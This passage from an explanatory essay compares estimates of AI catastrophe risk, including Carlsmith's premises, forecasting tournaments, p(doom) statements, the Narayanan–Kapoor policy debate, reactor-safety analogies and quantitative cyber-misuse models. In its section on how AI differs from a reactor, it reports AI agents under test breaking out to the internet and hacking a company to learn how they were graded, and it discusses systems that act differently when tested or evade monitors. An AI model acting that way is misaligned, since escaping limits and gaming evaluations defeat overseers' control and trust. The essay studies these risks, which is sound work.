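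The arithmetic is the same as for a reactor, but Rasmussen's team could look up how often a plant lost its outside power, and Carlsmith had no records for any of his steps. Small changes in his estimates also compound, so raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value, such as from 40% to 46%, doubles the result. The calculation doesn't estimate all the catastrophic risk from AI, because it covers only one route to disaster and leaves out others, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen.

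Splitting an argument into many premises can lower the final estimate. People are reluctant to call any claim about the future nearly certain, and their caution compounds when the probabilities are multiplied. Lowering each of six premises from 90% to 80% cuts the product from 53% to 26%. An analyst may also forget to estimate each premise as if the earlier ones were true. If power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, people have presumably tried and failed to prevent it, which should raise the estimated chance that they will fail again. The calculation also assumes that disaster is avoided if any premise is false, although the same disaster might happen in another way.

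Defenders of the method can reply that a single overall guess tends to be too high, because a vivid story often seems likelier than its separate steps would justify. Grace's respondents seem to have made that mistake about loss of control. The steps also help people locate their disagreements. Someone who puts the third premise at 80%, for example, can see that the total doubles. To test whether splitting the argument into six premises pushes the total down, an analyst can merge them into two or three and estimate those afresh. If the total changes a lot, neither estimate is very reliable.

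Alex Bates objected to using a single number for each of Carlsmith's premises. For his essay *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), he collected other people's probabilities for them. He then had a computer repeatedly draw a value for each premise and multiply the values, much as Rasmussen's team had done with failure rates. Most of the products were small and a few were large, and Bates summarised them as a risk of about 1.6%.

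That figure depends heavily on how Bates averaged the products. He used a type of geometric average, which gave low values the same outsized influence that the Lewis panel had criticised in the treatment of common-cause failures. Suppose two equally believable sets of premises give risks of 10% and 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 5%, and the geometric average is about 1%. If each set has an even chance of being right, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, although forecasters sometimes use geometric averages to combine several people's opinions.

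Bates's figure is also based on Carlsmith's model, so it leaves out the same routes to catastrophe. The spread of his results is more useful than the average, because it suggests that most of the risk comes from a minority of pessimistic combinations. Whether those combinations are realistic therefore matters more than the value of a typical one.

### Superforecasters and specialists

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on short-range questions. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments.

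*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the institute rewarded accuracy and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because it could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts about the end of the century, it used "reciprocal scoring" for distant questions, in which participants predict what other participants will say and earn rewards for coming close. This gives them a reason to study the other side's views, but no reason to report an unusual opinion of their own, even if it is correct.

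The tournament treated catastrophe and extinction as separate questions, as the institute's research director explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Hadshar reports, in an account written with the institute, that the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, while the median AI specialist put it at 12%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

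The specialists' figure for extinction is very uncertain. Grace and colleagues give a 95% range of 0.49% to 10%, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. These ranges show how much the median might change with a different sample of similar people, but not how far the whole group might be from the truth.

Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap, although both groups had read the same arguments. The institute later tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

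That second exercise also used a very strict definition, which required extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI that took control of the world but kept a few million people alive in a growing economy would not meet it.

Superforecasters know that dramatic predictions usually fail, and their habit of starting from past frequencies has served them well. But that habit was trained on questions about the next few months or years, and nothing like advanced AI is in the record. The specialists know more about AI, but many of them chose their field because they were already worried. Neither group's credentials settle the matter. (By 2025 it was clear that both had underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters more so.)

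The institute's newer panel asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts several times a year. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results from May and June 2026. This round used nearly the same definition of catastrophe as the tournament, but the experts answered separately for two scenarios. By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

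| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Splitting the question in this way separates a disagreement about how fast AI will improve from a disagreement about how dangerous it will be. But the result is not an overall probability until somebody says how likely each scenario is. If these were the only two possibilities and rapid progress had a 1 in 5 chance, the figure for 2100 would be roughly

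(0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 3.6%.

If rapid progress had a 4 in 5 chance, the overall estimate would be 8.4%. Even the figure for rapid progress is below the 12% that specialists gave in 2022. The two exercises had different participants, so the lower figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

The same panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters' median probability was 70%, slightly higher than the experts' 62%. This suggests superforecasters do not generally dismiss harm from AI. Much of the disagreement in 2022 may have been about whether a serious accident could grow into a global one.

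Another 2026 study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, shows how much the meaning of "catastrophic" can vary. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others said. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over five years and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm if business continued as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined figure would be lower, but still far above the institute's 1% for rapid progress. Either the Delphi experts had a much milder disaster in mind, or rating one risk after another inflated their answers.

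### Numbers without a method

Many people first hear of these probabilities as "p(doom)", a researcher's personal estimate of the chance that AI will end in disaster. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects several. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, and Elon Musk about 20%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said 10% to 20% in August 2026 and added that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

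People use "doom" for anything from extinction to losing control of society. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, as giving a 10% to 25% chance that something would go "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That description could include disasters from which humanity recovers.

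In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). The same month, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" but gave no number, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

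These statements are good evidence that some of the people closest to the technology are frightened, but they give little support to any particular percentage, because nobody can check the reasoning behind it. Reporters also tend to quote people with striking views, so the famous estimates are not a representative sample of expert opinion.

### Which estimates can be compared

Two estimates are directly comparable only if they share a definition, a date and any conditions. Sometimes one estimate can still set a minimum for another, because the first outcome entails the second. If AI kills everyone within ten years, it must also kill more than 10% of people within some five-year period. Hubinger's figure is therefore a minimum for his answer to the institute's question, and it is at least twice the 5% that the median expert gave for 2050 assuming rapid progress. The same reasoning doesn't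 work for disempowerment, because billions of people might survive it.

| What AI causes | By when | Source and method | Estimate | Compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death of 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2022 tournament | 2.13% (superforecasters), 12% (specialists) | 2026 panel, allowing for its scenarios |
| Death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2026 panel of experts | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | 2022 tournament |
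| Extinction | 2100 | 2022 tournament | 0.38% (superforecasters), 3% (specialists) | The tournament's catastrophe figures, which should be higher |
| Death of all humans | 2036 | Hubinger, public statement | More than 10% | 2026 panel, as a minimum |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | Grace and colleagues, survey | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Language models |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | Kauk, language models | Median 10% | Grace's survey, which the models may be echoing |
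| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Within 100 years | Grace and colleagues, survey | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | The undated survey figure, which should be at least as high |
| Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Carlsmith, six premises | About 5%, later more than 10% | Bates |
| Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | Bates, ranges for the same premises | About 1.6% | Carlsmith |
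| Extinction or a collapse lasting a million years | 2100 | Institute's group of 22 | 0.12% (sceptics), 20% (worried) | Only each other |
| "Catastrophic" harm, for each of 18 risks | 2030 | 2026 Delphi study | More than 10% | None of the others |
| Something "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | No date | Amodei, public statement | 10% to 25% | None of the others |

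## The dispute over using AI catastrophe probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They do not object to researchers making such forecasts or companies using them. But they argue that officials who restrict people's freedom because of an estimate must be able to explain it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can explain these estimates.

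A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting similar past events, by modelling how the event would happen, or by pointing to a good record of judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

### Counting, modelling and judging

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. The choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only about 20%, but choosing a reference class matters more in politics. When people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, and a forecaster could have counted failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For human extinction caused by AI, the suggested reference classes include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor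 argue that none of these helps to estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good model can make up for the lack of a precedent, as it does for asteroids. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, so scientists can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. But the danger from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable theory of either. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if they are right about the date, their method doesn't show whether people could control it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes extinction seriously, acknowledges that there is no standard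 method for calculating the probability.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and judgements vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and considered them ordinary speculation. The scenarios included an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, and an AI looking for resources in space and leaving people alone.

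Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a good model would still leave some guesswork. A careful forecaster has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong, as Ord and colleagues did for colliders, and can't calculate that chance from the model itself. The same is true of reactor studies, so this is a better argument for wide error bands than for rejecting every number.

### Measuring skill at rare events

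A good track record can be a reason to trust a forecaster's unexplained guesses, but not their guesses about rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that she never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the second forecaster misstates the probability of only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point.

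Forecasting contests often score forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under this score, an honest forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring one who habitually overestimates rare risks. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that this habit is "simply empirically undetectable".

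That claim is too strong, because the calculation behind it has the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under the logarithmic score. Only about 1,000 of those forecasts concern events with a true probability below 1%, so a test using only such events would need about 1,000 questions. Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, the 3/n rule suggests that 1% was too high.

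The objection still has some force, because it is hard to find a thousand rare events whose outcomes will be known soon, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 of them. Skill at forecasting one kind of event also may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a superb election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year.

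They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a high number. The score rewards reporting the mean of the probabilities the forecaster considers possible, weighted by how likely each is to be right, and this mean can be far above the median. Someone who thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the true risk should report about 3.4%. The mean is the right number for calculating expected harm, so reporting it is not really a bias, but in this example it depends almost entirely on the 10%, which may be the guess with the least support.

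### What a government has to explain

The Lewis panel used horse racing to show that opinions can be accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to argue that a tipster does not have to explain a forecast, because nobody has to bet on it, whereas a law binds even people who reject the forecast behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and run. The restriction would make companies and researchers give up something useful now because of a danger they have reason to doubt.

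Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how officials use the numbers. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would use that word for a figure about a thousand times smaller. With billions of lives at stake, a cost-benefit calculation could justify halting AI development over a 1% risk of catastrophe, so a drastic policy might depend on a number estimated without any method.

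Narayanan and Kapoor extended the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They say the effects of a policy are as uncertain as the risk, and officials may not even know whether it would help or harm. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies, for example, might keep it away from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is similarly more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill one another than of AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer measures that would help whatever the size of the risk, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against cyberattacks.

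*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, replied to the writer Derek Thompson, who thought that AI's unpredictable abilities justified extraordinary regulation. The essay accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but argues that a rule needs a stronger justification if it anticipates undemonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

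This is more practical than a ban on controversial beliefs, but officials can't apply it without some idea of how likely the harm is. They would be judging probabilities without writing them down, as the AEC's regulators did when they decided which accidents were "credible".

### The case for stating a number

Hickman (2024) similarly argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that Narayanan and Kapoor have their own model of the future but have not put numbers on it. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and, before that, the Forecasting Research Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that good policies should suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean.

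One of Hickman's examples shows, partly unintentionally, why numbers are useful. A sceptic puts the chance of AI extinction at 1 in a million, and a worrier puts it at 10%. Then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic had given this a 1% chance and the worrier 80%, so the sceptic is far more surprised and raises their estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000, while the worrier raises theirs only to 10.2%.

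The sceptic's new figure is impossible. The chance of both the attack and extinction can't be more than 1 in a million, so once an attack with a 1% chance has happened, the chance of extinction can be at most

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Nobody could have caught this mistake if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely".

Hickman also argues that numbers make people accountable. In December 2021 Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. They had raised it to 70% by 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of forecasting and want more forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, provided the questions are precise. They deny that success on such questions is much evidence that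 someone can forecast extinction. Hickman thinks it is some evidence, because people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress probably misunderstand how it works.

By that standard, events have counted against the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who relied on these estimates should favour this group over the AI specialists. But in 2022 the superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. An AI system did so in July 2025. Anyone who gave a low probability of extinction because they expected slow progress now has a reason to raise it. The result doesn't prove that the superforecasters' extinction estimate was too low, though, because people may build very capable AI and still control it.

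Stated numbers also let outsiders compare people's beliefs with their actions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that the heads of leading AI companies had given estimates of about 10% to 25% while continuing to build the technology.

These probabilities are still not measurements. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing subjective probabilities with familiar chances, such as a roll of the dice. A person who gives human extinction from AI a 10% chance is about as confident of it as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. A government can report that many experts are this confident, but it can't treat the 10% as a property of AI in the way that a failure rate is a property of a pump.

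### Whether doubt favours restrictions or freedom

In a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, a reader asked how the two could be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to make the risk worse if nobody can estimate that risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this in a footnote. They argued that advocates of restrictions rely on high estimates and so have the burden of defending them, which meant the essay did not need to examine why the estimates might be too low. This establishes who has to make the case, but not which policy is safer. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions are dangerous because they concentrate power, but this too is a prediction about an unprecedented situation, with no reference class or tested theory behind it. The principle about freedom has a similar gap, since a government that allows a dangerous technology also exposes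 people to a risk they may reasonably reject.

Williams shares much of their scepticism about the speed of change, but finds none of the sceptical arguments conclusive. He thinks sceptics must accept that the other side may be right, and that this possibility should strongly influence collective decisions. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied to the 2025 essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which rejects setting some risks aside as speculative.

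Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved some way in this direction. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and hacked another company. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. They now want urgent action against AI cyberattacks, although they are not certain that attackers will gain the advantage. They based this view on evidence about one specific danger, without needing an overall probability of doom. But they also accepted that a plausible danger can justify action before the worst harm has happened.

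### When a bound is enough

An official choosing a policy may only need to know whether the risk is above some threshold. Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would do damage L, and a policy costing C would cut its probability by a fraction r. On a simple cost-benefit test, the policy is worth adopting if

p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L).

Suppose the catastrophe would cause $100 trillion in damage and a policy would reduce its risk by one-tenth. The policy is then worth adopting at a cost of $10 billion if the risk is above 0.1%, and at a cost of $1 trillion if the risk is above 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics, who gave a probability of 0.12%, and worried specialists, who gave 20%. If those figures applied to this catastrophe, both groups should support the $10 billion policy and only the worried group should support the $1 trillion one, so their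 disagreement about the probability would matter only for the more expensive policy.

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* uses a bound of this kind. It argues for precautions and urgent research if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology they can't be confident humanity would survive. This is much easier to defend than a 1% chance of extinction, because it requires only a lack of confidence about survival. But it doesn't establish which precautions to take. *Radical Optionality* starts from a "real possibility" that AI will transform society as deeply as the industrial revolution within ten years. It argues that governments shouldn't wait for proof, because they need years to build the necessary expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, because they also want more technical expertise in government and more research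 on risks.

The bound argument fails when people disagree about whether a policy would help. If banning open models might raise the risk, r could be negative, and no value of p would settle whether to ban them. Much of the dispute over restrictions is about r, although p gets most of the attention.

Another commenter on the 2024 essay pointed out that p also depends on what people do about the danger. If astronomers were sure to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. The useful number is the risk without the programme. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of normal product development. An official needs two estimates, one with the policy and one without. Rasmussen's team could provide such a pair for monthly tests of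 the check valves at Surry, but nobody can yet do this with similar confidence for an AI law.

The threshold also becomes meaningless if the damage is large enough. Counting the loss of all future generations might multiply L by 10,000, which would lower the 0.1% threshold to 1 in 10 million. Nobody could show that the risk is below that, so almost anything expected to help would pass the test. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God.

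### What the Lewis panel would accept

In 1978 the Lewis panel had to decide how much to trust numbers based partly on opinion. The table applies the panel's main tests to the AI estimates.

| Test | *Reactor Safety Study* | AI catastrophe estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Did the experts have experience of the events? | Yes for many parts, none for a burst pressure vessel | None for a global loss of control, some for smaller failures |
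| Did they judge single steps and not the whole accident? | Yes | Yes in Carlsmith's calculation, no in most surveys, tournaments and public statements |
| Did they give bounds where data were poor? | Often not | Sometimes, but the ranges are very wide |
| Can outsiders follow the reasoning? | With great difficulty | Easily for Carlsmith, partly for the tournament, hardly at all for surveys |

Lewis and colleagues called subjective probabilities necessary and appropriate, so they would not have accepted a general objection to them. They asked analysts to identify such probabilities clearly and define the limits of their validity. But they wanted extra caution with results that depended heavily on judgements about events nobody had experienced. Most AI estimates depend almost entirely on such judgements, and a researcher who answers "5%" in a survey is giving a single opinion about the entire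 catastrophe.

Carlsmith's six steps come closer to what the panel wanted. Engineers and economists have experience that helps them judge whether companies will have strong incentives to use capable AI, but nobody has experience of AI systems permanently disempowering humanity, so that step resembles the case of the burst pressure vessel. Following the panel's approach would mean reporting the steps separately and showing how much the total depends on the weakest one.

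Where data were inadequate, the panel wanted analysts to state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable". This partly supports both Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about precise percentages and the argument that a decision may need only a bound. But Kauk reports that the answers in Grace's survey ranged from 0% to 100%, which rules out nothing. A lower bound that sceptics also accept would be more useful, even if it were only 0.1%.

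The panel treated its uncertainty about the core-melt estimate as neither reassuring nor alarming. This counts against inferring that the AI risk is small because the estimates of it are weak. The panel also told the NRC not to use the study's absolute risk figures "uncritically" for public policy, which is milder than Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to ignore AI catastrophe probabilities. But the study drew on thousands of component records, and the panel might have been harsher about a survey.

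Hickman's argument about accountability holds only in part, because someone who publishes a forecast for 2100 under their own name gets none of the quick feedback that racing handicappers get. Forecasts of next year's AI abilities do provide some.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that any estimate of AI doom is subject to uncertainty about which options people will have and which outcomes are possible. The panel would have recognised this problem as incompleteness. Reactor analysts could check their list of routes to an accident against incidents, but an AI forecaster who gives only a total probability has no such list to check.

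### How AI differs from a reactor

Reactor engineers had failure rates for pumps and valves, and a plant kept roughly the same design for years. AI changes much faster. Williams reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months since 2024, an 8- to 16-fold increase each year. Test results may therefore be of little use in judging systems released a year later.

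An AI system may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested, whereas a pump's chance of failing doesn't depend on whether an inspector is watching. The OpenAI agents hacked the other company to find out how they were being graded. An AI system working against its operators is more like a saboteur than a stuck valve, so AI forecasters are trying to quantify a kind of danger that Rasmussen's team left out.

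In other ways AI is easier to study than reactors. A company can run the same AI system thousands of times, change one condition and run it again, whereas nobody could melt 1,000 reactors to see how often the containment held. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 independent trials without a dangerous action would put the rate below 1 in 1,000 under those conditions, and a laboratory might complete them in days. Researchers can also examine an AI system's internal workings while it runs, but nobody could look inside the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island during the accident.

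These trials can provide the rates for individual steps that AI forecasters lack, such as how often a system tries to evade its controls or a monitor misses the attempt. They can't measure how often such a failure would lead to a catastrophe, because that depends on how companies, governments and other AI systems respond. The rates are also less reliable the less the trials resemble real use, and a system that recognises the test may pass all 3,000 trials and still be dangerous outside the laboratory.

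## Models of AI risk borrowed from safety engineering

Since 2025, several research groups have tried to replace the single percentage with a model whose parts outsiders can check. They were also dissatisfied with AI companies' usual practice of testing whether a system has a dangerous ability and adding safeguards if it does, because such a test doesn't measure how likely harm is or how much the safeguards reduce it. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) want analysts to be able to say, for example, that a system's test score makes them 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. If such a claim were wrong, it would be much easier to disprove from later losses than a warning of "significant" harm.

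*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses all three main proposals and lists the problems that remain unsolved, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Its co-authors include people behind each proposal, and much of the paper is therefore self-criticism.

### Listing the hazards first

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and that an AI system may fail in new ways. They compare assessing such a system's risk to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

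The "PRA for AI" framework starts from four kinds of "aspect": what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, assessors consider the hazards of both competence and incompetence. For example, an AI that knows a lot of chemistry might help a poisoner, while one that knows little might give a factory dangerous advice. Assessors then trace pathways forward from aspects to possible harms and backward from harms to aspects, much as reactor analysts do with event trees and fault trees.

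To estimate how likely a harm is, assessors can multiply three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(the ability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it).

Because there is so little data, the assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, instead of choosing exact numbers. A workbook combines the results into a report card, and the assessors record their evidence and assumptions alongside it.

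Bands avoid the false precision of a figure like 3.7%, but the uncertainty grows quickly when analysts multiply the bands. Suppose the three probabilities lie between 10% and 100%, between 1% and 10%, and between 0.1% and 1%. The product could then be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. That range spans a factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of 25 for the *Reactor Safety Study*'s error band.

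The framework's main strength is its list of hazards, which requires assessors to look beyond the dangers people already talk about. Murray and colleagues worry that the list could become overwhelming, and their own method starts with a few representative scenarios.

### Attackers, attempts, success and harm

The scenario method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each one into quantities that somebody could measure.
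3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its scores on standard tests, called benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at each score.
6. Combine the answers, with their uncertainty, into an estimate of the total harm.

For deliberate misuse, the calculation is

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

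An invented example shows how it works.

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 300 | 1.5 times |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 5 | 8 | 1.6 times |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 2% | 2 times |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | 1.25 times |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $120 million | 6 times |

The difference of $100 million a year is the "uplift", the extra harm due to the attackers' access to AI. None of the four quantities more than doubles, but together they multiply the harm by six. Analysts can use logarithms to divide the increase among the four. The chance of success doubles, so it accounts for log 2 / log 6, or 39%, of the increase. The larger number of attackers accounts for 23%.

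The chance of success itself depends on several steps. Suppose an attacker has to get into a network, run malicious code, gain administrator access, spread to other machines and copy the data out. If each step works 40% of the time once the earlier ones have worked, the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time (0.4^5). If AI raises each figure to 46%, the attack succeeds about 2% of the time, so a small increase at every step doubles the result, as in Carlsmith's calculation.

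### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They took the possible attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They estimated the risk without AI from police figures, security companies' reports and past cases, mostly from before attackers used AI widely, and had a specialist review each scenario.

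The researchers measured AI ability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They asked experts to imagine an AI system that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones, then to estimate each quantity in the scenario. For a ransomware attack on a small business, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of ability, giving a best guess, a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates.

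The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts made their estimates, discussed them in a session run by superforecasters, and then revised them. The researchers had the resources to do this for only one scenario. For the other eight, they used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. They then combined the experts' ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation like the one Rasmussen's team had used.

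The table shows how AI of October 2025 changed the expected yearly loss, compared with no AI.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Deceptive emails and altered invoices | Rose most |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data with bought passwords | Rose |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing passwords to sell | Rose |
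| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a bank or company's systems with traffic | Rose |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized business | Rose |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware against a large company | Fell |
| Leading hacking organisation | Sabotage of a regional power company | Rose |
| Leading hacking organisation | Sabotage of a large power company | Rose |
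| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against an arms manufacturer | Fell |

The two falls are doubtful. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would sometimes mislead or slow down skilled attackers, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates. This cut off the high values, which lowers the mean, so at least part of the fall probably came from how they expressed their uncertainty.

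The ransomware attack on a small business was the only scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' figures as with the simulated experts'. If the same bias affected the other eight scenarios, their totals are too low.

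The human answers were not a reliable standard either. One expert's estimate for a world with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability. The distribution of the human experts' total was also so skewed that its mean was above the 75th percentile. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less harm from a more capable AI, which makes little sense here because the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

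The comparisons within a scenario are more useful than the totals. No single quantity explained the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause. Across the scenarios, AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but think defenders could use the results to set priorities. The NRC gave its staff similar advice in 1979.

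As with the *Reactor Safety Study*, it is unclear whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. The researchers raised them by assuming that attackers could get past all of an AI company's safeguards and that defenders would not improve, but lowered them by leaving out many kinds of attack. Their "current" AI is now more than a year old, so their second setting, in which AI can solve every task on both benchmarks, may now be more realistic. The estimated losses were significantly higher in that setting.

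### One ability that helps at every step

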